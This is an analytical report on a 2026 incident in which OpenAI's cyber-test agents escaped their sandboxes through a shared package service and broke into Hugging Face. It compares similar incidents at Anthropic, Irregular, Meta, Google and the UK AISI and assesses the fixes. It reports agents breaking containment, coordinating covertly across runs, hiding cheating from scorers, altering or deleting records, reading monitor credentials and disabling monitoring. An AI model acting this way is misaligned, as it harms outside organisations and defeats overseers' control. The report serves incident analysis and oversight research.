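There had also been warnings that a model able to break out of a sandbox might try to. Epoch AI described a case at the UK institute in which a model accidentally received an impossible cybersecurity challenge, tried to get directly into the systems that ran the test, and set off a security alert. ExploitGym contained tasks that might have the same effect. Its creators have said that some may be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI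 could have counted its unsolved tasks beforehand and asked what a persistent agent would do when it got stuck on one.

Some people at OpenAI had considered this kind of behaviour. Bhardwaj told his audience on July 1 that models might try to take control of a system in an "overzealous" attempt to help. The Stack also cited a Financial Times report of a warning to OpenAI that its way of training models might end with one breaking loose and hacking. Models had already shown in tests that they could get out of their environments. The Stack's summary doesn't give the warning's source or date, so it is hard to judge how specific the warning was.

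Borah (2026) took the opposite view in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He argued that nobody could have predicted this particular behaviour because, while an engineer can list the paths that conventional software might take, an agent treats restrictions as obstacles and looks for ways around them.

Epoch AI agreed that the exact details would have been hard to predict, but an engineer can secure a boundary without knowing which part of it a model will attack. Borah concluded that companies should control what an agent can do instead of trying to guess its next move, and he criticised the shared service for having broader access than it needed. If agents are as unpredictable as he says, OpenAI had more reason to contain them tightly.

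In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argued that OpenAI had relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test, with little context. A long task can create new risks as it proceeds, so he thought each change in risk should prompt a reassessment of what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether it should continue.

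OpenAI restarted the cyber tests on July 7, which it had not yet disclosed when he spoke. The restart strengthens his criticism, because by then OpenAI no longer needed outside benchmarks to know what its agents could do.

### Why controls need to be independent

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared weakness can matter, since OpenAI has not published failure rates for its controls. Suppose three controls stand between an agent and the internet, and each fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

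Now suppose that a tenth of each control's failures come from a common cause that disables all three at once, such as a flaw in a service they all depend on. A standard approximation for the chance of losing all three is:

βp + ((1 − β)p)³

Here p is the chance that a single control fails, and β is the share of failures due to the common cause. Both are 0.1 in this example. The first part of the formula, βp, is the chance that the common cause occurs, which is 0.01. The rest is the chance that the three controls fail separately, which is 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total is about 0.0107, or 1 in 93. Total failure is almost eleven times as likely as before, even though each control is just as reliable.

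Adding more controls does little about this. A fourth control with the same weakness improves the odds only from 1 in 93 to 1 in 99, whereas four fully independent controls would give 1 in 10,000. Halving the share of common failures helps more, bringing the odds for three controls to about 1 in 171.

The formula also treats failures as accidents, although agents search for weaknesses and try again. One pass through ExploitGym takes at least 898 attempts, one for each task. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape would be about 59%. If the chance per attempt were 1 in 93, an escape would be practically certain. In July the attempts were not independent, because agents passed on what they had learned.

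Artifactory was the shared weakness in OpenAI's containment. The company had blocked direct connections to the internet and given each run its own container, but agents could use Artifactory to get around both protections. This is why the outbound network controls could work as intended on July 9 without containing the agent.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI described its containment changes on August 26. Many were still in progress, and the company said some research was slowly resuming while other work needed further upgrades.

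Of OpenAI's changes, the new limits on outbound connections best answer Boone and Williams. OpenAI is restricting its research clusters to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations, and it bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service. This still isn't the physical separation Boone wanted, because those workloads are still allowed to use a cached internet service for specific purposes. The exception matters because in May agents got online through OpenAI's controlled relay for web pages.

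OpenAI dealt with Keirstead's objection in July by removing Artifactory from the research containers. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services, which addresses Borah's point about excessive access. But OpenAI's plan does not explain how agents will now get their packages. The company may have adopted something like Keirstead's read-only store, or it may put a better-protected live service in Artifactory's place. The second option would leave part of his criticism unanswered.

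OpenAI has strengthened its sandboxes and added network barriers, changes relevant to Card's complaint about weak controls. High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and cluster levels. OpenAI has also added controls meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

This could provide the independence that the July design lacked, depending on details that OpenAI has not described, such as whether the same administrators' credentials give access to both layers. On July 19, agents read secrets that included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so a single breach endangered more than one kind of control.

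OpenAI responded differently to Guido's point about disabled protections, because it still runs these tests without its usual filters. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in evaluations.

OpenAI is developing tools that would partly address Alabi's criticism by using its own models to attack its research environments regularly and check whether the barriers hold. This would retest the environments as they change, but Alabi also wanted the company to reconsider the model and its task during a run. The tools have a reasonable chance of finding flaws like those in Artifactory, since OpenAI's models have already found such flaws.

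## What did experts say was wrong with detection and response?

After OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, critics turned from asking how the agents had got out to asking why nobody had stopped them. OpenAI disclosed that staff had noticed the agents misbehaving in late May and again in June, well before the break-in. OpenAI can be excused for a barrier that failed because of an unknown flaw, but not for carrying on after staff saw agents getting around it.

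IANS, a firm that advises corporate security teams, described the breach as a failure of incident response in its news analysis *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Jessica Hebenstreit, one of its experts, appreciated the disclosure but said it made OpenAI look worse. Axios also reported, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

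These criticisms cover three faults. Staff may not recognise a signal, may recognise it but not tell anyone with authority, or may have no clear right to stop the test. OpenAI seems to have had all three problems, and better alarms would mainly help staff recognise signals.

### Was there time to react?

In a commentary on OpenAI's Black Hat talk, WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, called the incident a human failure to control the agents. It rejected the explanation that an AI attack is over before anyone can respond. The dates support this view, since 46 days passed between the first sighting in May and the break-in at Hugging Face.

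In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, Kyle Ryan of the security startup Pensar called the agent "insanely noisy" and described the break-in as more a failure of defence than a feat of attack. He was talking about Hugging Face, whose tools recognised an attack but didn't raise a strong enough alarm to page anyone in time. His description also fits OpenAI, where the agents' traffic crashed the package service, Artifactory.

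A noisy attack can still be hard to stop. Dan Guido of Trail of Bits warned in the same article that the hard part may now be picking the real attack out of thousands of failed attempts. Forlini reported that the agents did work hard to hide their cheating from the test's automatic scorer, partly by altering records of their own actions.

### Signals that nobody recognised

Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack in July that proper monitoring would have notified staff the moment an agent broke out. Staff received no such notification in July. He also said that OpenAI appeared to have no monitoring of the test environment beyond a record of the models' output, but the June alert, which OpenAI had not yet disclosed, shows that he was wrong about that.

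The event table in OpenAI's report lists several steps that apparently set off no alarm. After the May sighting, agents used Artifactory to contact an outside website on June 4 and one of Artifactory's internal interfaces on June 12. By June 17 they were exchanging messages through a second Artifactory server. When the service crashed late on July 4, OpenAI's systems didn't raise an alert until the next day, and the company doesn't explain the delay. On July 9, network controls blocked an internet connection from an agent that had taken over its virtual machine. OpenAI mentions no alert for this either, though it should have been a strong warning.

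Jake Williams, who had criticised the containment in July, told IANS that OpenAI's security team clearly knew agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt. He called this "nothing short of negligence". A court might not agree, but his criticism is hard to rebut when applied to the July 7 restart. Staff could have put an alarm on a server that agents had just taken over without predicting the agents' next method. OpenAI lists blocked routes and restricted requests among its repairs, but no new monitoring.

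### Signals that did not reach the people in charge

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers the worst failure to be that staff saw agents exchanging messages during training and treated it as acceptable. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he wrote that he could understand everything else, but called this a complete failure of "security and security culture".

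Mowshowitz recounts that earlier in August, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, had denied that the company knew about the agents' communication when it restarted the tests. According to the technical report, the responders who had investigated the June alert did know, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not. If the leaders had known, they might have asked how so many separate agents had come to use the same exploit.

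Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had published almost nothing about its employees' reasoning. The next day, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, he criticized the lack of self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI's event table supports this criticism. It lists the agents' actions to the minute but skips from June 26 to June 29, omitting the June 27 alert and the advice to let the test continue. OpenAI mentions both only in the text.

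Mowshowitz also noticed a difference in wording. In the blog post accompanying the report, OpenAI wrote that early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but in the report itself it wrote "could". The weaker word alarmed him. The choice may reflect legal caution, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week, according to Axios.

Legal caution might also explain why OpenAI didn't say who gave what advice. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Until it publishes more, outsiders can't tell whether the June decision was one person's mistake or normal practice at OpenAI.

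### Who could stop a test?

On June 27, on-call staff "advised" that stopping the run was not required. OpenAI doesn't say whom they advised or who had the final say. It has since promised to clarify who may pause or end such activity, which suggests this was unclear.

Stopping a test may also have been difficult. In August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task, model or agent. Without it, responders in June might have had to find the relevant runs one by one.

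On-call staff may also have been reluctant to delay a test. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a September 2026 New York Times report in DT Next, describes how two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said no additional security measures followed.

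OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. The Times had seen the employees' messages, which are good evidence that they gave the warning. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the employees, whom the newspaper did not name. There is no evidence that the people on call in June knew about the exchange. But if executives generally answered warnings this way, an engineer would find it harder to decide to stop a test on a Saturday.

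### Earlier warnings about escapes

Other employees had reason to expect an escape. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*, the Financial Times report drew on more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, only some of whom mentioned a warning about OpenAI's training methods. Testing and security staff were reportedly "freaked out" by the incident but not surprised.

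According to The Decoder, an OpenAI employee told TIME that models had escaped from sandboxes before. The employee said the company tried to patch the gaps each time but could not patch against everything a creative AI might do. Models had also reportedly shut down monitoring systems during earlier tests.

Three news organisations found people inside or close to OpenAI who described warnings or earlier escapes. Most of these sources are anonymous, and people may remember a warning as more specific once it has come true. The emails to executives are the most useful evidence because the employees were warning specifically about monitoring. The other accounts mainly show that OpenAI already knew its models might escape.

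### Was the behaviour too new to recognise?

OpenAI offers a partial defence in its report, saying that agents can behave in new ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising such behaviour may take specialists from several teams. A security engineer who sees scanning may assume that it belongs to a hacking test, and a researcher who sees a model cheating may treat it as an ordinary training problem. Both could be partly right without realising that agents in separate runs were cooperating.

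Communication between agents was also less obviously wrong than it sounds, because OpenAI lets agents delegate work to one another and exchange messages in some training and evaluation runs, according to its accompanying post. Someone who saw the messages might have thought this feature was switched on. But in most runs the agents were supposed to be isolated, and the responders on June 27 knew that the agents were using a package service as a message board, a use OpenAI had not designed it for.

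Willison (2026) was more sympathetic on August 8. He suggested that the lax monitoring made more sense if the trouble began while OpenAI was training a new model, because the company was presumably running thousands of tasks at once and staff could overlook a few agents leaving messages in filenames. He thought this explained the poor monitoring but did not excuse it, and he said he knew little about how such training works.

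Willison wrote before OpenAI disclosed that staff had seen the message board. His explanation still works for the messages that nobody noticed, but it doesn't explain why staff who did notice messages failed to tell the leaders responsible. The novelty defence has a similar limit. Unexpected network scanning and unauthorised internet access are familiar warning signs in ordinary security work, so staff could have treated them as an incident without a theory of AI cooperation.

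### OpenAI's new response protocol

OpenAI is adding its protocol for misbehaving models to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Together with the new chain-of-thought monitoring, it is meant to work roughly as follows:

1. An automated monitor or an employee notices behaviour that calls for escalation. OpenAI's examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another organisation's security controls. Each severity level will have its own response.
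2. If the chain-of-thought monitoring raises the concern, its two half-hour limits apply: one for notifying staff and, after the most severe alerts, one for establishing that the alarm is false or else pausing the activity. Paged staff may also end the experiment.
3. People with defined decision rights decide whether to isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and eventually restore the activity.

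The expectation to pause is probably the biggest improvement. In June, the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff are expected to pause when unsure, and anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alarm is false. This also makes it easier for junior on-call staff to pause, because they can point to the rule instead of defending a personal judgement.

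The severity levels could still cause problems. Mowshowitz suspects that staff confused how severe an event's consequences were with whether it showed that something had gone fundamentally wrong. The May message board had done little visible damage, so a scale based on damage would have ranked it low. OpenAI's inclusion of unauthorised coordination is encouraging, but the company did not say in August how severe the coordination must be to trigger a page.

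The protocol was also unfinished. OpenAI wrote that it was still developing the severity triggers and a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff did not respond. In November it introduced Control Room, a system that lets it halt runs quickly and in which an automated monitor can trigger a halt. This provides much of the automatic stop that WeLiveSecurity had called for.

IANS also recommended that companies isolate a misbehaving agent and investigate before restoring its access. OpenAI's protocol is supposed to determine who approves a restart, but the company doesn't say what that person must find out first, which was the problem with the July 7 restart.

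### What would the new rule have done on June 27?

The June 27 alert came from a conventional network tool. OpenAI describes the two half-hour limits as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, so they might not apply to an identical alert today. But the severity triggers are supposed to cover security signals as well as model behaviour, so such an alert should enter the same process if OpenAI connects the two systems.

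The activity the responders found that day matches at least two of OpenAI's examples, unauthorised coordination and an attempt to get around a boundary. They could hardly have called the alarm false, because they had just confirmed that the activity was real. If they had followed the new rule, they would have paused the run, probably the same day, before agents first ran their own commands inside Artifactory.

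Involving the safety and research teams might have mattered as much as the pause. Researchers who knew the runs were supposed to be separate could have explained why the messages were alarming. Leaders might then have known about the message board before they approved any repair or restart.

The ambiguous term "false positive" weakens the rule. It could mean that the suspicious activity did not happen, or that it happened but was harmless. Under the second meaning, someone could dismiss real scanning as normal in a test of hacking ability, which may have happened in June. OpenAI could fix this by requiring a pause whenever activity extends beyond the assigned targets, whatever staff think the model was trying to do.

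### Would the new monitoring have caught the agents?

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The event table shows that agents first obtained internal credentials from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11. If that is the breach OpenAI means, the page would have gone out before 04:38 on July 10.

By then, agents had been on the public internet for more than two days. "More than a day" may be a cautious figure. If it isn't, the monitor would have missed the escape at first and reacted to something later. The difference matters because agents broke into a Modal customer's application at 08:30 on July 9, and a page sent 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have come too late for that customer.

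A page is also only a warning, like the June alert. The new system would have prevented the breach only if the person on call had acted on the page and the stop had worked.

The number of false alarms also matters, and OpenAI's claim doesn't include a rate for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor checks 10,000 runs a day and wrongly pages staff for 1 in 1,000 of them. Staff would get ten false pages a day and have half an hour to disprove each one or pause the work. They might soon start dismissing the pages. A monitor set to page less often would avoid this but could miss a real attack.

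In the technical report, OpenAI doesn't name anyone outside the company who has checked the claim. It doesn't say whether the claim was among the findings it asked CrowdStrike to validate. It also doesn't say whether it ran the July records through the monitor or estimated the result another way.

An outside reviewer could probably check OpenAI's claim about July. METR and Redwood Research, the non-profit investigators, received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, mostly from July 7 to 13, according to Forlini. A reviewer could run those through the monitor together with transcripts of ordinary work, then record when it would first have paged someone and how many false alarms it raised. Testing how well the monitor handles unfamiliar misconduct would require examples that its builders had not seen.

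OpenAI makes a similar claim about auto-review, a feature of its coding product that has a second model check certain actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs that OpenAI tested. Mowshowitz finds such results believable but considers them a bare minimum. The results also make OpenAI's choice not to use comparable monitoring in its tests look worse, since the company already had the technology.

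### The August pauses and the restart

Once OpenAI's leaders understood how serious the incident was, they did pause training for two weeks and put many Astra workloads on hold. On the day the technical report came out, Axios wrote that OpenAI was still pausing some work and delaying Astra's release.

These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI would accept delays to its most important projects. But senior leaders ordered them after weeks of public criticism and had time to consider the decision, so the pauses are much weaker evidence of whether a person on call would stop a test because of one ambiguous alert.

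OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on August 28, as its September post *Path to Astra* confirmed. It was much more careful than it had been with the July 7 restart, having expanded its monitoring and set conditions for bringing back individual models, including restricted environments and review. But two days before the August restart, it had described the severity triggers and the automatic shutdown for unanswered pages as still in development. Unless OpenAI finished both in those two days, it resumed the run while still relying on people to recognise a serious warning and answer the page.

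## Did incidents at other organisations show the same faults?

Within two months of OpenAI's admission in July, three other AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that models had acted against outsiders during cyber evaluations. In most of these cases, as in OpenAI's, the test environment was more open than its operators thought and nobody read the logs in time. But there is no public evidence that staff elsewhere saw agents misbehaving and let the test continue.

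### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began checking its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by July 24. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

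All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, the firm that had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, supplied the environment. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't have to break out of the test environment to reach the internet. Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular.

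The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target, and carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public package store. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
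- An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. On July 27, three days after finding the incidents, Anthropic told Irregular and two of the three victims, neither of which had noticed anything. It could not reach the third at first. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

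Anthropic's later explanation, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, supports him. The company admitted relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Since April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but this work overlooked evaluations, especially those in contractors' environments.

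Anthropic also disclosed a mistake in training that resembles OpenAI's handling of the June alert. Automated monitors had flagged flawed training tasks, including some that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives. The company suspects such tasks contributed to the models' behaviour in the incidents.

On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR, the non-profit investigator. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reported that an early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable. After eight failed attempts to quit, the model broke into somebody else's machine. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts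 and found no other case as severe.

The September assessment also changed the account of the earlier incidents, adding that Opus 4.7 had deleted records. Anthropic partly withdrew its July explanation that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. When the company reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

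Anthropic found that new monitors designed to read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled them too. The company says its live blocking monitors catch such behaviour reliably. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring also examines actions, which should help, but Anthropic's result is a good reason to test it on models whose written reasoning is misleading.

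### Irregular and its other clients

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 about a similar incident. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Opus 4.7 had made the same mistake, so both incidents may have come from the same exercise, though neither company has confirmed this.

Meta disclosed its case in the first week of August. It blamed a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Meta had learned of the problem from Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*.

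Google's case was the last to be reported. In September, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular said that all four developers' cases were the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. Constantin dated all the incidents to May, which conflicts with Anthropic's dates of January and April.

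Irregular has been much less open than Anthropic. Martin reported on August 7 in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) that the firm would not say whether the problem had affected other clients. If it told Google in late July, it already knew of another case. The firm published a review of the incidents a week later, but did not give the total number of attacks. Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, criticised the review's "marketing spin" and said its wording made several break-ins sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

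In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* that the isolation controls were not set up as intended, and that the firm had fixed the fault "during the same day where everything happened". That can only mean the firm repaired the fault on the day it discovered it, because models had been reaching the internet from Irregular's tests since at least January, and Anthropic says neither company knew until July.

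Checking whether the environment could reach the internet would probably have exposed the fault. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber evaluation with seven models. AISI staff deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

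In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome in several incidents.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected, or about one in five. The runs weren't independent, though, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI reported that Sol reused a credential left by another developer's agent. Agents in separate runs had also shared resources through OpenAI's package service, but this time the agents came from different companies.

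AISI responded much faster than OpenAI had. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on the morning of July 28, and the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, and the institute had no dedicated live monitoring for the evaluation. It admitted that it had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

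Unlike OpenAI after its June alert, AISI stopped the test. Its decision was easier, because its agent was plainly targeting a public project and the institute had no product to launch. Still, its response shows that a team can stop a test quickly without specialised monitoring.

### Two more cases at OpenAI

In June, OpenAI's agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company reported this to the Australian government on September 10, at least 72 days later. Anthropic's three days are counted from the discovery of its incidents, so the two figures can't be fairly compared. The date OpenAI discovered the intrusion would show how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting.

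The other case happened after OpenAI had announced its August repairs. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that on September 20 an agent in a training run got around limits on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, which was a better response than in June. But tighter limits on outgoing connections were among its main repairs, and this agent still got past the limits on its run.

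### How the cases compare

The table leaves out the Hugging Face incident. A dash marks details that are unconfirmed.

| Case | Fault in the test environment | Who found or reported it | Time until discovery | Notification | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | Irregular's environment had internet access by mistake | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days after discovery; one victim not reached at first | METR, under an eight-week agreement |
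| Anthropic, fourth incident | Same fault | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | About 7 months | By September 9 | METR, under the same agreement |
| OpenAI, Irregular test | Same fault | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 | — | By August 4 | Irregular's own audit |
| Meta | Same fault | Irregular told Meta | — | — | — |
| Google | Same fault | Irregular told Google in late July | Up to about 3 months | Public confirmation in September | — |
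| AISI | Deliberate internet access without live monitoring | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | AISI told OpenAI after 6 days | METR review planned |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | — | — | — | Government told at least 72 days after entry | — |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Agent got around limits on internet access | — | — | — | — |

Irregular audited the OpenAI case from outside OpenAI, but it was examining its own mistake, so the audit is weak evidence about whether anyone should have caught the fault earlier. Anthropic's agreement with METR is much stronger as written. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident periods and lets employees share confidential information.

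### One weak company or weak common practice?

Similar checks elsewhere found break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, which suggests the trouble was not peculiar to OpenAI. If a single company was at fault, Irregular is a more likely weak point than OpenAI, because one fault there accounts for all the known cases at the other three developers. Constantin argued that these cases therefore reflect how laboratories manage suppliers, whereas four laboratories separately losing control would have been evidence of what models can do.

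She is right that these cases shouldn't count as separate containment failures, because they share a common cause. But Irregular's faulty environment doesn't explain why Anthropic left its transcripts largely unread for months, and it played no part in the AISI incident or the Hugging Face break-in. Weak practices shared across organisations therefore explain more of the evidence, although some practices matter more than others.

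One mistake had wide effects because developers relied on the same contractor. Irregular had only about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe, and is one of the few firms that specialise in this work. A developer can check for itself that a contractor's environment is closed. Dropping outside testers would be a poor remedy, because developers use them partly to avoid assessing their own work.

Internet access is harder to judge. Bloomberg reported that both Lahav and AISI think controlled access may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities. AISI's mistake was allowing it without live monitoring or clear instructions about what agents could do online. Irregular's clients intended to have no connection, so they had even more reason to treat any outside traffic as an alarm. StartupCafe quoted some specialists who thought the press had exaggerated the incidents, but it also noted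 that someone should have monitored outside traffic and stopped the tests immediately.

Late review of logs is the shared fault with the most evidence. Anthropic found its incidents within a day of searching, so the evidence had already been available. Other developers learned about theirs from Irregular, which suggests that their own monitoring hadn't detected them either.

Another shared weakness was giving agents tasks they could not complete as intended. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, the internal research model could not reach its own, and Opus 4.6 had broken its target. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI had much the same problem with the unsolved ExploitGym tasks.

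AISI cautioned that such tasks aren't the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed. But a tester can check in advance that a task is solvable, and Anthropic now asks its partners to do so.

OpenAI still stands out because its staff saw trouble in May and June and the tests continued, but the contrast with Anthropic may be smaller than it looks. Casar complained that Anthropic had not said whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23, whether anyone had kept network logs, or who was responsible for reading them. Anthropic said that neither company knew about the misconfiguration, but someone could have seen odd traffic without understanding what it meant.

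### What so few cases cannot show

After Anthropic's July disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. More disclosures have followed, but most came from the same faulty environment. Apart from OpenAI's own incidents, that leaves two independent examples: Irregular's environment and AISI's evaluation.

How often agents take unsanctioned actions can't be determined from the published numbers. In its first search, Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. AISI's figure includes failed attempts and comes from a hard exercise with internet access deliberately allowed. Anthropic's covers many kinds of test and leaves out the runs that its first search missed. Neither rate is a good estimate for another company's tests.

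These cases also can't show how much each practice raises the risk. That would require comparing them with organisations that used the same practices without an incident, and such organisations have little reason to publish details. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is useful, but we can't tell from one such result whether METR had better controls, easier tasks or better luck.

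The known cases are also a minimum, since most became public only because the organisations chose to disclose them. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* noted that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI did not disclose until Reuters reported it. Disclosures clustered between July and September, but this is weak evidence that incidents became more common that summer, because OpenAI's admission had prompted Anthropic to search old records and Anthropic's findings had alerted Irregular.

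## Which standards should these procedures meet?

Outsiders can learn little about the quality of a company's safety procedures by counting incidents, because so few become public. They can also compare the procedures with a standard, but no established standard specifically covers a company that has to contain its own model while testing the model's hacking ability. The closest are a scale for protecting model weights, general cybersecurity standards, the methods of safety engineering, and the AI companies' own frameworks. These measure different things, so a company can do well on one and badly on another.

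### RAND's five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) published a five-level scale for protecting them. Each level describes the most capable attackers that the protection can probably withstand.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. The researchers generally assigned each defence to the level meant to stop the least capable attackers who could realistically use the method it blocks.

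| Level | Attacker | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL-1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, minimal permissions, regular software updates |
| SL-2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews, responders always available |
| SL-3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, approval by several people for sensitive access, attacks staged by an elite outside team, two independent layers of security |
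| SL-4 | Leading state hacking groups in their ordinary operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL-5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. RAND considered SL-5 unattainable in 2024, partly because developers would first have to create some of the necessary tools. A first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for that level, appeared in May 2026.

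In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL-3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The rating estimates how well the companies could resist theft. It does not mean that anyone has stolen a model, as newmoney's *Financial Times* pointed out.

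Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, was harsher. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as saying the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state such as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories should be "required to do a lot more".

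Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). RAND includes insiders among the attackers that an SL-3 system should stop. The admission therefore supports Rosen's view, unless Anthropic meant insiders more skilled than the disgruntled employee RAND describes. Anthropic replied in December that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments.

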